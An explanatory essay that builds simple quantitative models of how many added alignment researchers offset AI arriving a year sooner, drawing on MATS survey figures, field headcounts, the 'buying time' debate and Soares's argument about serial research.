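# Exchange rates between a year of AI timeline and added alignment researchers

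## What the exchange rate is and why it is wanted

MATS is a training programme for people who want to work on AI alignment, which Marius Hobbhahn and Tilman Räuker describe as bringing the goals of artificial systems into line with those of humanity at large. Over four years it has taken in 446 fellows, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, and about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) surveyed graduates of the programme's first four rounds. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were doing alignment research, in a job or on their own, and one person (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. Two more capabilities workers replied too late to be included in the statistics. Two of these three people worked at the AI company Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model.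 More than half of the alumni surveyed never replied, and people who have left alignment have little reason to, so the true share working on capabilities may be higher.

So the programme adds alignment researchers but also speeds up AI to some degree. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Ryan Kidd (2023), who co-leads MATS, responded to critics who thought this speed-up was serious. Kidd argued that most scholars would have ended up in AI anyway, since the typical one was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. Kidd also estimated that one additional typical scholar working on safety is worth roughly five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers, reasoning that much capabilities work is irrelevant and that safety has more easy discoveries left.

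That trade-off compares only numbers of people, so it doesn't show how much sooner the extra capabilities researchers make powerful AI arrive, which is what worries the critics. Writers on alignment forums and on those of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) have therefore built small models that weigh time against researchers. They need an exchange rate, which is the number of added alignment researchers, working from now until transformative AI, that offsets its arriving one year sooner.

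### Terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In these models, alignment research is useful only if it is done before transformative AI arrives. The timeline, written T, is the number of years left until then. Acceleration shortens the timeline and delay lengthens it. Hobbhahn and Räuker count anything that speeds up AI development as acceleration, including by-products of safety work, such as a more efficient training technique discovered during alignment research.

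Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The models assume that transformative AI carries some of this risk and that alignment research reduces it. Without both assumptions, the ratio that defines the exchange rate can't be calculated.

The average value of a researcher also differs from the marginal value, which is the difference made by adding one more. Suppose, with invented figures, that 600 researchers together remove six percentage points of existential risk, an average of 0.01 points each. Because people already work on the most promising problems, the 601st researcher might raise the total only to 6.002 points. The marginal value is then 0.002 points, a fifth of the average, and a programme that recruits the 601st researcher should claim the smaller figure. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, a spreadsheet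 model, was corrected for this after a commenter raised the point. The added rows estimate the value of one extra person from a guess about how much would change if the field were half its size.

### The ratio

Write R(N, T) for the amount of existential risk that the world removes before transformative AI, given N alignment researchers and T years. The exchange rate E is the risk removed by one more year divided by the risk removed by one more researcher:

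E = [R(N, T + 1) − R(N, T)] ÷ [R(N + 1, T) − R(N, T)]

An action that adds n researchers and brings transformative AI d years closer breaks even when n = E × d, where E is the exchange rate. If E were 365, a number chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple, one added researcher would make up for one lost day. A programme that brought transformative AI ten days closer would then need to add more than ten researchers to have a net benefit, so 20 would be enough and five would not.

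A ratio is useful partly because it avoids some of the hardest questions, such as how much alignment research matters. Suppose an enthusiast thinks it matters a great deal and a sceptic thinks it matters a tenth as much. If a year helps only by allowing more research, the sceptic values both the year and the added researchers at a tenth of what the enthusiast does, so the two agree on E. They no longer agree if a year also brings other benefits, such as time for governments to pass laws. The sceptic then thinks a year is worth more researchers than the enthusiast does.

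The formula also describes small changes better than large ones, such as losing one year out of five. If returns diminish, the lost year is worth more than an extra year would have been, and the hundredth recruit adds less than the first, so making up for a whole lost year takes more than E recruits. The difference hardly matters for actions that shorten the timeline by days or weeks, as most of the disputed actions do.

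### Which researcher

"One researcher" can mean a year of someone's work, a whole career, or work from now until transformative AI, and the exchange rate depends on which is meant. Suppose for illustration that 100 people working until transformative AI offset a lost year, and that the timeline is five years. Each person supplies five researcher-years if the date doesn't change, or four if their recruitment brings it a year closer. The exchange rate is therefore 500 or 400 researcher-years. If recruits leave the field after two and a half years on average, it takes about 200 of them to supply the 500.

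Careers are the riskiest unit because a forty-year career does not fit into five years. Five hundred researcher-years equal twelve and a half such careers, but thirteen recruits could not supply them in five years.

People who promote the field often count careers. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, gives the example of BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. (Fieldbuilding means recruiting, training and supporting people in the field.) BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of those 1,000 only 10% more likely to join, BlueDot deserves credit for nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, but a sensible way to allow for people who would have joined anyway. The estimate doesn't include how many years of work those 100 careers contain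 before transformative AI.

The same gap appears in the usual argument for recruiting. Asya Bergal (2026) gives the simple version in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, which is that someone who spends a little time getting an equally talented friend into the field for life almost doubles their own lifetime impact. Suppose the recruiting takes a year. Over forty years, the pair then do 78 years of research, compared with 40 for the recruiter alone, a factor of 1.95. With five years left, they do eight years of research instead of five, a factor of 1.6, so recruiting still wins on these figures, but by less.

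The most convenient unit for judging a recruit is the amount of work they do before transformative AI arrives, because it already excludes work done after that point. Its drawback is that it depends on the length of the timeline. A researcher does four times as much work in a twenty-year timeline as in a five-year one, so anyone using a different forecast has to recalculate the exchange rate.

### Order and speed

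The idea behind the exchange rate is older than the models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up those that protect against it. *Differential progress* recounts that Bostrom offered this as an alternative to the view that worries about existential risk call for slowing technology as a whole. On Bostrom's account, the order in which technologies arrive matters more than how fast they arrive, just as a vaccine is worth far more if it arrives before the epidemic.

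Even a technology that is certain to be developed can come ten years earlier or later, before or after its safeguards. This weakens the objection, discussed in the introductory piece *Differential technological development*, that steering technology is futile because somebody will eventually develop anything feasible. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues have since developed the concept in a full paper, *Differential technology development*, with AI and biotechnology as the standard cases. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving has used the concept to think about which sciences to speed up and which might create new risks if they moved faster.

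For alignment, the advice seems plain enough: get alignment research done before transformative AI. But this principle doesn't settle whether to take an action that speeds up both. The ratio of alignment researchers to capabilities researchers doesn't settle it either. Suppose there are 600 alignment researchers and 6,000 capabilities researchers, and a programme adds 100 to each group. The ratio improves from 1:10 to about 1:8.7, but the new capabilities researchers also bring transformative AI closer. Whether the larger alignment field gets more done in the shorter time depends on how much closer. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development*, a post that applies the idea to alignment research, made a similar complaint: "I kind of want you to get quantitative here?" The commenter pointed out that almost everything people do has some effect on timelines, and that other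 effects are often much larger.

### Who wants the number

Funders have the most direct use for an exchange rate. Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds recruitment and training, including MATS. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. She grants that such work can do harm, for example by misrepresenting ideas to the public or putting off people who would have been sympathetic, but her examples don't include faster AI progress. She thinks the good has outweighed the bad, based on an overall judgement of the field's record. That judgement may be right, but a sceptic can't check it. An exchange rate would at least let the two sides find out whether they disagree about the researchers gained, the days lost, or how many researchers a day is worth.

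People choosing a career face the same trade-off at the scale of one person's work. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* says that a job at a company building the most advanced models may be the best option for some readers, but that some of these jobs may be extremely harmful. Someone weighing such a job against an alignment post elsewhere, or against working to buy time, as some writers have urged, is implicitly comparing alignment research with days of AI timeline.

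The exchange rate also matters to AI companies, because some of them justify building powerful models by the safety work this makes possible. According to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a safety researcher at such a company gains plenty of computing power, money, and access to models that may be well ahead of anything public. Hobbhahn and Räuker describe several positions on whether such gains justify acceleration. The strictest is that anything that brings powerful AI closer is bad. Others accept some acceleration so that the best models on offer are also aligned, or so that careful developers can decide who gets access. They found none of these positions clearly superior. They list about a dozen considerations and say which position each one favours, but not by how much, which would be hard to do without a common unit. Companies still face this question, and Fortune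 (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic both seemed to be struggling to balance safety research against model development as they prepared to sell shares to the public.

Critics of early field-building could use the rate to settle an argument about the past. The field grew from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, by 80,000 Hours' count. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some people think the field has done more harm than good so far, for instance by drawing attention to how much money AI could make. Critics also point to companies whose founders came out of the same circles, and to RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a training method from alignment research that helped make chatbots into products. Whether gaining a thousand people was worth it depends on how many days the field took off the AI timeline and how much each day was worth.

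### The parts of a model, and an example

A full model starts with the amount of research, which depends on how many people do it, how fast their number grows, and how long they have. It needs a rule for how output rises with headcount, since some work takes calendar time however many people join in, and a way to convert output into risk removed. Recruits may also bring in further recruits. The model then needs to convert people, papers and money into days of acceleration, and to put a value on each day that includes the effects of a longer timeline apart from research. It matters which days are lost, because a year now, with a small field and weaker AI systems to study, differs from the last year before transformative AI. If AI systems come to do most alignment research themselves, human headcount may stop being the right measure. All these inputs are uncertain, so a careful model gives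 a range of answers, which can include both "worth it" and "harmful".

Holding one case fixed helps show which inputs matter. The case here is a field of 600 alignment researchers that grows by 21% a year, with five years left until transformative AI. If nothing disturbs that growth, the field will have about 1,560 people at the end. Five years is a round number chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not a forecast.

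The other two figures come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, in which Stephen McAleese estimated that 604 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety in 67 active organisations. This excludes about 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess of each organisation's size. He estimated that Google DeepMind had 30 people, but one commenter thought it had more than 40. Another noticed that his figures for past years keep rising as he finds people he had missed, and suggested that the present count might be too low by 50 to 100%.

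The growth rate of 21% a year is less certain. McAleese gave every organisation its 2025 staff from the year it was founded, so he counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. This makes the early totals too high, as he agrees, and so understates growth. His headline figures of 300 people in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply growth of 26% a year, though he covered more organisations in 2025. The illustration keeps 600 people and 21% because both figures are published and close enough to work with.

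## The simplest model multiplies researchers by years

In the simplest model of the exchange rate, only the total number of researcher-years matters, so an extra year or an extra researcher is worth whatever it adds to that total. For example, 600 people working on alignment for five years do 3,000 researcher-years of work. The model comes from an argument about how alignment researchers should spend their time.

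In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez advised many alignment researchers to stop working on alignment itself and try to delay powerful AI instead, which they called buying time. Akash Wasil posted a copy of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022). Much of the mathematics comes from readers' comments on the essay.

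### The case for buying time

Someone who does a year of alignment research adds one person's work, while someone who delays powerful AI by a year gives every alignment researcher another year. This was the main reason Larsen and colleagues gave for working on delay, and they thought it was stronger if the extra year came at the end, when the field is largest. They also expected the best researchers to be perhaps 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, so a median researcher who delays AI gives more time to people who can use it better.

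They mostly proposed persuasion. They expected AI companies to slow down if the people running them worried more about existential risk and had concrete precautions to take. Their follow-up, *Ways to buy time*, suggests conversations with researchers at these companies, experiments that show alignment failures in real systems, and criticism of the alignment methods that companies expect to work. It also suggests evaluations, tests that might reveal dangerous behaviour in a model and lead its developer to delay release.

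They estimated that about 80% of alignment researchers were working directly on alignment, and thought 50% should be, with the other half buying time. They wanted the share of competent community-builders doing the usual work of recruiting alignment researchers to fall from about 90% to 70%, with the other 30% buying time. In giving this advice, they assumed that alignment is hard and that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was 5 to 15 years away.

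### From a rule to a rate

A commenter called Emrik turned the multiplier into a rule. Suppose an average researcher could either do n years of alignment work before transformative AI or use those years to delay it by m years. If p people work on alignment, the research adds n researcher-years and the delay adds m × p. Delaying is better if m × p is greater than n.

With 600 researchers and five years left, a researcher who spends those years on alignment contributes as much as one who delays transformative AI by 5/600 of a year, or about three days. A researcher who could delay it by a week through five years of effort should do that, while one who could delay it by only a day should stay in research.

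The exchange rate is the same rule turned round. If one person's work until transformative AI is worth T/N years, then one year is worth N/T people. It also follows from the ratio of marginal values. Total research is N × T, so one more year adds N researcher-years and one more researcher adds T:

E = N ÷ T = 600 ÷ 5 = 120

At this rate, a training programme that adds ten researchers breaks even if it brings transformative AI 30 days closer.

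The figure of 120 holds only for small changes. If the field loses a whole year, 600 people do 2,400 researcher-years of work in four years instead of 3,000 in five. Adding 120 people raises the total only to 2,880, because the recruits also have only four years. It takes 150 recruits to get back to 3,000.

Emrik also noted that, in this model, a 1% increase in the number of researchers, their speed or their remaining time has the same effect on total research, so doubling the field is as good as doubling the time left. One commenter on the essay by Larsen and colleagues thought this favoured recruitment, because the field was small enough to double fairly easily, while buying time means getting many organisations to stop doing something they have strong incentives to do. The technical field has since doubled.

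The rule assumes a researcher of average ability, which matters if talent is as uneven as Larsen and colleagues believed. Suppose six of the 600 each do 50 times as much as any of the other 594. The field then does the work of 894 ordinary researchers, and a year is worth about 179 ordinary recruits or fewer than four exceptional ones. An ordinary researcher who switches to buying time breaks even at two days of delay, while an exceptional one needs 102 days. This fits the essay's advice that people with a fair chance of being exceptional should stay in research, but Larsen and colleagues thought it extremely hard to tell which of the top 10% of junior researchers would turn out to be exceptional.

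### Which headcount to use

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* still has the newest full count, from September 2025. If the technical field has kept growing at 21% a year, it had about 770 people by December 2026, and the exchange rate with five years left is 153 added researchers per year of timeline instead of 120.

Including the 500 or so non-technical staff in the original count gives 1,100 people and a rate of 220. That is reasonable if people in policy and advocacy reduce risk as much in an extra year as researchers do. But the 220 are then workers of either kind, so applying the rate to a programme that trains only researchers requires assuming that the two kinds are worth the same.

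Staff at the AI companies are especially hard to count. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, tallied about 373 people focused on making AI safe at four companies, with some 200 of them at OpenAI. McAleese's count has only 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI. The two were probably counting different jobs. If all 200 belong in the technical field, it has about 785 people and the exchange rate is 157 added researchers per year of timeline.

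Others would count far fewer. According to *PSA*, a post from June 2026, almost nobody in AI safety works directly on aligning superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). A commenter disagreed with "almost nobody" but still estimated that probably only a few hundred people do direct alignment work. With 300 people, the rate would be 60.

However, a narrower definition doesn't lower the rate if it also applies to recruits. Suppose only half of the 600 do relevant work, and only half of new recruits will. A year then adds 300 relevant researcher-years and an average recruit adds two and a half, so a year is still worth 120 recruits. The definition matters when a programme's recruits are more or less likely to do relevant work than the people already in the field. By contrast, if the count misses half of the field, the rate doubles.

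### A growing field

So far the field has stayed the same size for five years. In the running example it grows by 21% a year, and then the last year before transformative AI is the most productive one. Acceleration removes time from that end. (Losing an early year instead would cost less research.)

By the end of five years, the field has 600 × 1.21⁵ people, or about 1,556. An extra year at that point is worth about 1,556 researcher-years. A recruit who starts today still adds only five, assuming that the recruit doesn't bring in anyone else. The rate becomes

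E = 1,556 ÷ 5 ≈ 311

With growth, it therefore takes more than two and a half times as many added researchers to make up for a lost year. Emrik had already noted that a growing community strengthens the case for buying time. Losing the whole fifth year removes 28% of all the research done before transformative AI in the growing field, compared with 20% in a field of constant size.

The result depends on future growth. At 26% a year, the rate implied by the headline counts for 2022 and 2025, the exchange rate would be 381. If growth continued at 21% for two years and then stopped, the field would level off at about 880 people and the exchange rate would be 176. Using 311 means assuming that the field will grow to more than two and a half times its present size within five years.

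### Crowding

The model also assumes that 601 people do exactly 1/600 more research than 600. In practice, a larger group may duplicate more work, compete for the same mentors and computers, or spend more time coordinating. Some research also takes calendar time that adding people can't shorten.

A common way to represent this is to make research per year proportional to N^λ instead of N, where λ, the crowding exponent, lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 there is no crowding. At λ = 0.5, four times as many people do twice as much research. For a field of constant size, total research is then N^λ × T. One more year adds N^λ, and one more researcher adds approximately λ × N^(λ−1) × T. Dividing the first by the second gives

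E = N ÷ (λT)

With λ = 0.5, a year in the running example is worth 600 ÷ 2.5 = 240 added researchers, twice the rate without crowding. The square root of 600 is about 24.5, so the field produces 24.5 units of research a year. Adding a 601st person raises this by only 0.0204 units, half the average of 0.0408 per person, and by about 0.102 units over five years. An extra year still adds the full 24.5 units, because the field already has its 600 researchers. Crowding reduces the value of a recruit but not of a year, so it takes more recruits to match a year.

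Emrik similarly suggested that the value of buying time rises with the number of alignment workers, while the value of joining them probably falls, because of coordination problems and because the easiest discoveries have already been made. But only coordination problems change the exchange rate. They depend on how many people are working at once, so they belong in λ. Running out of easy discoveries depends on how much research people have already done, and it reduces the value of the next researcher-year whether that comes from a recruit or from more time.

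In the earlier invented example, the 601st researcher removed only a fifth as much risk as the average researcher. If crowding is the only reason, λ is 0.2 and a year is worth 600 recruits. If the only reason is that others have already taken the best problems, a year is worth 120. Evidence that recruits add less than average isn't enough to choose between these figures. We also need to know why they add less.

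The table combines growth and crowding for several timelines. All the figures are illustrative and assume 600 researchers at the start, growth of 21% a year where the field grows, and λ = 0.5 where there is crowding.

| Years left | Constant field | Constant field, crowding | Growing field | Growing field, crowding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 300 | 600 | 439 | 797 |
| 5 | 120 | 240 | 311 | 486 |
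| 10 | 60 | 120 | 404 | 483 |
| 20 | 30 | 60 | 1,358 | 904 |

If the field stays the same size, a longer timeline always lowers the number of added researchers equivalent to one year, because each recruit has longer to work. If the field grows and there is no crowding, that number falls as the timeline lengthens to about five years, then rises because the field becomes so large by the end. The running example is close to the minimum.

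With five years left, growth and crowding together give a rate of 486. Multiplying the two effects separately would give 622, which is too high because today's recruit spends the early years in a smaller, less crowded field. With twenty years left, crowding even lowers the rate. The field would by then have 27,000 people, and crowding would make an extra year worth less compared with the work a recruit does at the start. The last row mainly shows that nobody should extend 21% growth for that long, since a field of 27,000 isn't a serious forecast.

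### When the value of research cancels out

None of these calculations needed an estimate of how much risk a researcher-year removes. Let Q be total research and f(Q) the risk it removes. The first researcher-years may remove a lot of risk and later ones much less, so f can be a curve of almost any shape. A small increase in research removes extra risk equal to the slope of the curve, f′(Q), multiplied by the increase. In a field of constant size without crowding, the exchange rate is

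E = [f′(Q) × N] ÷ [f′(Q) × T] = N ÷ T

The slope cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the enthusiast and the sceptic from earlier agree on the exchange rate. If the enthusiast thinks each additional researcher-year removes 0.001 percentage points of existential risk, an extra year removes 0.6 points and an extra researcher removes 0.005. The sceptic's figures are a tenth of these, so the rate is 120 for both.

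The break-even point for a large change also doesn't depend on the shape of f. If 750 people working for four years do as much research as 600 people working for five, they remove the same amount of risk.

The effectiveness of research no longer cancels out if time also reduces risk in some other way. Suppose each extra year removes another 0.3 percentage points of risk because governments have longer to prepare. For the enthusiast, a year now removes 0.9 points and is worth 180 researchers. For the sceptic, it removes 0.36 points and is worth 720. Effectiveness also fails to cancel out if the added researchers do good or harm outside their research, for example by advising governments.

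When the timeline is uncertain, the exchange rate depends on how quickly returns to research diminish. Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in two years or in eight, for an average of five, and the field stays at 600 people. If every researcher-year removes the same amount of risk, the exchange rate is still 120 researchers for one extra year. If instead each doubling of total research removes the same amount of risk, the rate is about 188. It is higher because an extra year is then worth four times as much in the two-year case as in the eight-year case, while an extra researcher is worth the same in both.

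### The cost of buying a year

A year may be hard to gain even if the exchange rate is high. Linch, another commenter on the copy that Akash posted, estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 30,000 people trying to advance AI. On that basis, buying time should be about 100 times less efficient on average than alignment research, so a person would need to be about 100 times better at buying time to justify switching to it. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* later gave a figure of perhaps 100,000 capabilities researchers, which would raise the factor to more than 300.

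Emrik replied that the number of people advancing AI cancels out because it reduces the chance of success for both alignment research and buying time. In a field of 300 researchers, the average one does about 0.3% of the research. To break even, that person needs to delay AI by only 0.3% of a year, or about 1.2 days, for each year spent buying time.

Linch disagreed that the opposition cancels out. If alignment researchers found a cheap technique that worked, AI companies would probably use it and might even be grateful. Delaying powerful AI goes against those companies' interests, and persuading them to do it gets harder as more people have a stake in the technology. Emrik agreed, but added that having more AI researchers also means good arguments could reach more people.

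The two sets of numbers are compatible. Suppose AI progress is proportional to the number of people working on it, and that someone buying time cancels out the work of one of the 30,000 capabilities researchers. A year of this work delays transformative AI by 1/30,000 of a year, or about 18 minutes. The break-even delay is 1.2 days, about 100 times as long. So Emrik's threshold is correct, and Linch's factor of 100 is the number of capabilities researchers whose work each time-buyer has to cancel to reach it.

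With 600 alignment researchers and still 30,000 people working on capabilities, the number of people whose work each time-buyer has to cancel would fall to 50. There are probably more than 30,000, since one commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the capabilities field is growing by 30 to 40% a year. If alignment grows by 21% a year, the number each time-buyer has to cancel rises by about 7 to 16% a year.

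Persuading 50 or 100 people one at a time to quit their jobs sounds hopeless, but an evaluation might cancel as much work if it prompted a leading company to hold back a model and other companies followed. Larsen and colleagues estimated that each hour an alignment researcher spends on delaying AI could yield 1.5 to 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality. Ignoring the adjustment, in a field of 300 that is 1.8 to 6 days of delay for each year worked, equivalent to cancelling the work of 150 to 500 of Linch's 30,000. They called several of their assumptions conservative. But they gave the estimate in a footnote without the calculation and said they were revising it, so it is better read as the influence they expected than as evidence that anyone has it.

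The proposed split is more demanding than the rule for one person, because every researcher who leaves makes the remaining field smaller. In a field of 300, cutting the share doing direct alignment work from 80% to 50% leaves 150 researchers instead of 240. With five years left, 240 researchers would do 1,200 researcher-years of work. The remaining 150 would need eight years to do as much, so the 90 who switched would together have to delay AI by three years. If the field grows by 21% a year, the delay needed falls to about 1.6 years. With strong crowding (λ = 0.5) and no growth, it is about 1.3 years, since the researchers who left were adding less than the average. These figures are somewhat too high, because some of the proposed work, such as experiments demonstrating alignment failures, is also alignment research. Even so, the switch requires a delay of a year or more, which is much harder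 to achieve than the marginal rule's few days per person would suggest.

Attempts to buy time also risk shortening timelines. The commenter Habryka thought many of the proposed activities do this, because people who hear how powerful AI could become often want to help build it. Max Clarke argued that clumsy outreach could fail and make later cooperation with AI researchers harder, whereas failed alignment research usually leaves things as they were. Others replied that alignment research has itself advanced AI capabilities. A commenter on *Ways to buy time* thought about half of the suggestions would do net harm if people carried them out poorly, and that people probably would. The same commenter thought safety and governance teams inside AI companies were already doing the other half and were better placed to do it.

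The multiplier applies to these failures too. With 600 researchers and five years left, an outreach effort that brings transformative AI three days closer eliminates as much research as one person would do in those five years.

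## Research that more people cannot speed up

In the product model, enough recruits can make up for any loss of time, although crowding raises the number needed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long devoted to the theory of alignment, disagrees. In *A note about differential technological development*, from 2022, Soares argued that some alignment research takes a certain number of calendar years however many people work on it, and that this serial time is what the field is short of.

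### A fixed minimum

Soares gave a toy model in which aligning AI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at once, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four 25-year chunks, which can run in parallel but which nobody can finish sooner. Alignment therefore takes at least 25 years. Forty people are enough to do it in that time, with four on the long chunks and 36 doing five short pieces each.

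Now suppose that powerful AI is 26 years away, and that a project would complete all 900 years of parallel work but bring AI two years closer. In a field of 40 people, the project is worthwhile under the product model because it gains 900 researcher-years and loses only 80. Soares calls the trade a death sentence because the remaining 24 years are one year too few to finish any of the four long chunks.

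The table shows how many added researchers would make up for losing two years, in a field of 600 that doesn't grow.

| Years left before the loss | Product model | Soares's toy model |
|---|---:|---|
| 5 | 400 | None needed, since the work could not have been finished anyway |
| 26 | 50 | No number is enough |
| 27 | 48 | None needed |
| 40 | 32 | None needed |

The product model's result changes gradually, while the toy model's jumps. In the toy model, the loss makes no difference with 27 years or more, because the serial work still fits, but with 26 years it no longer fits and everything is lost. In the running example, the five years left are 20 too few for the serial work, so neither another year nor another researcher makes any difference, and the exchange rate is undefined (zero divided by zero).

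The jump depends on treating the 25 years as exact. Soares acknowledges elsewhere that support staff and other helpers might make a leading researcher about twice as fast. In the 26-year case, the people on the long chunks would need to work only about 4% faster to finish in 24 years. The discussion *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* suggests ways to speed researchers up, such as hiring people to cook and mow the lawn for them, or keeping tutors in advanced mathematics on call. So some recruits could save serial time, though not much, since doubling the speed would still leave twelve and a half years of work.

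### Whether researchers stack

In a companion argument, Soares said that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled people don't finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Each new researcher with a strong vision seems to go off in a new direction. Soares sees no synergy between the programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's early theorists, and doesn't think later arrivals have sped up either one. He also tried several times to get people capable of leading research to pursue the same direction, and failed. In his toy example, every visionary's approach would work, but only after 30 years of study, so the first solution arrives 30 years after the first visionary started, no matter how many others join.

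This is one insider's impression of a handful of people. A commenter on *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* offered a different explanation, based on experience in academia. The commenter estimated that, even among competent researchers interested in the same topic, only between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 pairs would see a new problem the same way, get on well and make each other more productive. Ten researchers form only 45 pairs, so they would probably contain no match. But 600 researchers form about 180,000 pairs, which would include 180 to 900 good ones. If the commenter is right, researchers' efforts might add up better in a larger field, provided that well-matched researchers can find each other.

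Others replied that researchers don't need to help each other if they are searching for the same thing. Woods and Ace wrote that one of the field's new researchers might be just a year away from the crucial insight. A commenter on their post doubted that progress tracks headcount closely.

A small example shows how much this reply depends on the length of the paths. Suppose each path takes a random time, 30 years on average, and is equally likely to succeed in any year that it is still running. With n paths, the first success comes after 30/n years on average. A commenter on Soares's argument pointed out that this is as fast as if everyone had worked together on one project. The chance of at least one success within T years is

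1 − e^(−nT/30)

With six paths and five years, the chance is 63%. The chance depends only on n × T, as in the product model, but with paths in place of researchers. Another year is worth 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 new paths, or 120 recruits if one recruit in a hundred opens a new path. This is the same rate as before.

However, the formula lets a path succeed in its first month. Another commenter noted that Soares's point still holds if every path needs some minimum time. The table gives the average number of years until the first success if each path takes four years plus a random time that averages 26 years.

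| Paths | Always 30 years | Random, average 30 | At least 4 years, average 30 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 30 | 5 | 8.3 |
| 60 | 30 | 0.5 | 4.4 |

With a minimum of m years, the exchange rate in paths is n ÷ (T − m), because only the time beyond the minimum can produce a success. For six paths, five years and a four-year minimum, the rate is six new paths per year, or 600 recruits. This rate applies to small changes. If the field loses the whole fifth year, the chance of success falls from 21% to zero, and adding paths cannot restore it.

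The reply also assumes that the paths are independent. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* suggests setting up a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a manager, and expecting perhaps 1% to pay off. If the teams' chances are independent, a hundred teams have a 63% chance of at least one success, and a thousand are almost certain to have one. But if they start from the same ideas, they may all fail together. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a 2026 experiment in which nine copies of a Claude model, working as researchers, got slightly different starting places so that they wouldn't pursue near-identical ideas. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, this variety was critical to the result. Recruits who take the same course and read the same papers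 may likewise add fewer independent paths than their number suggests.

### Which alignment work is serial

Soares's rule of thumb is that research can be done in parallel when it is close to observing how present-day systems behave, because many people can make observations at once. Work that needs a good theory or the right concepts is more serial. In the worst case, a field has to train a new generation of researchers in a half-right theory before anyone is both skilled enough to see what is wrong with it and young enough to start again. If alignment needs three such rounds, Soares doubts that any number of people could complete them in five years.

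On this view, a project that produces two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress can still do harm, because it usually advances alignment work that could be done in parallel while reducing the time left for work that must be done serially. Soares is more favourable to some theoretical research that might also advance capabilities, partly because its alignment progress is serial.

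The argument also requires AI development to be less serial than alignment. Yudkowsky (2013) had already suggested this in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (FAI means friendly AI). He thought faster economic growth would help unfriendly AI more because it "probably parallelizes better and requires less serial depth of research". *Economic growth and parallelization of work* replies that growth should favour serial work, because a richer economy saves researchers time on everything else, so each gets more done before a successor has to start again from ignorance. The reply is convincing about growth, but it doesn't carry over to acceleration in general. A more efficient way to train models brings the deadline closer without giving alignment theorists more time each day for research.

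*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that technological progress often has to wait for experiments that researchers can only run one after another or can't easily speed up, such as drug trials on people. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, makes the same point about AI. Training a model includes computations that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten each one. Trammell compares this to a robot factory, which couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers arrived, because they would still have to find, make and test improvements over several rounds. But better tools can raise the limit. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once. A fixed serial minimum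 like Soares's doesn't account for such improvements in tools.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers are the bottleneck and that they have far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. If so, recruits should help with experimental alignment work. But Wen, Qiu and colleagues do experiments themselves and are describing that kind of work. The problem they gave to AI agents, training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, also had a single measure of success. Anthropic acknowledges that this made it well suited to automation, and The Decoder adds that most alignment problems are much less clearly defined.

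People also dispute whether alignment needs much theory. In the 2026 discussion under *PSA*, one commenter described theoretical alignment as in a slump. Five years earlier, people had expected human-level AI to require deep insights into what intelligence is. Developers instead got most of the way to it by trial and error, with a narrow understanding of their models, and the commenter expected alignment to advance in the same way. Another participant granted that theory without experiments has a poor record, but argued that the relevant experiment for superintelligence means building the thing that kills everyone. If results from weaker models carry over to much stronger ones, much of the serial theory may be unnecessary.

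### What history shows

Soares's main examples are Einstein's general theory of relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. He thinks each required someone to withdraw for years and rethink the basic concepts. A critic answered that collaborators had greatly helped both men. Another pointed out that engineering speeds up in wartime, when countries put more people on it. Someone else replied that this works only once a problem is well specified, and that alignment isn't yet.

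Commenters on *PSA* debated similar cases. One claimed that almost every major science grew out of trial and error, with theory coming later. Others offered general relativity, the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft as counterexamples. One of them estimated that a stealth aircraft's shape, which designers could compute from theory, cuts its radar signature by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, while special materials cut it only about tenfold. The first commenter replied that bomb designers had to measure essential quantities that they couldn't derive from first principles.

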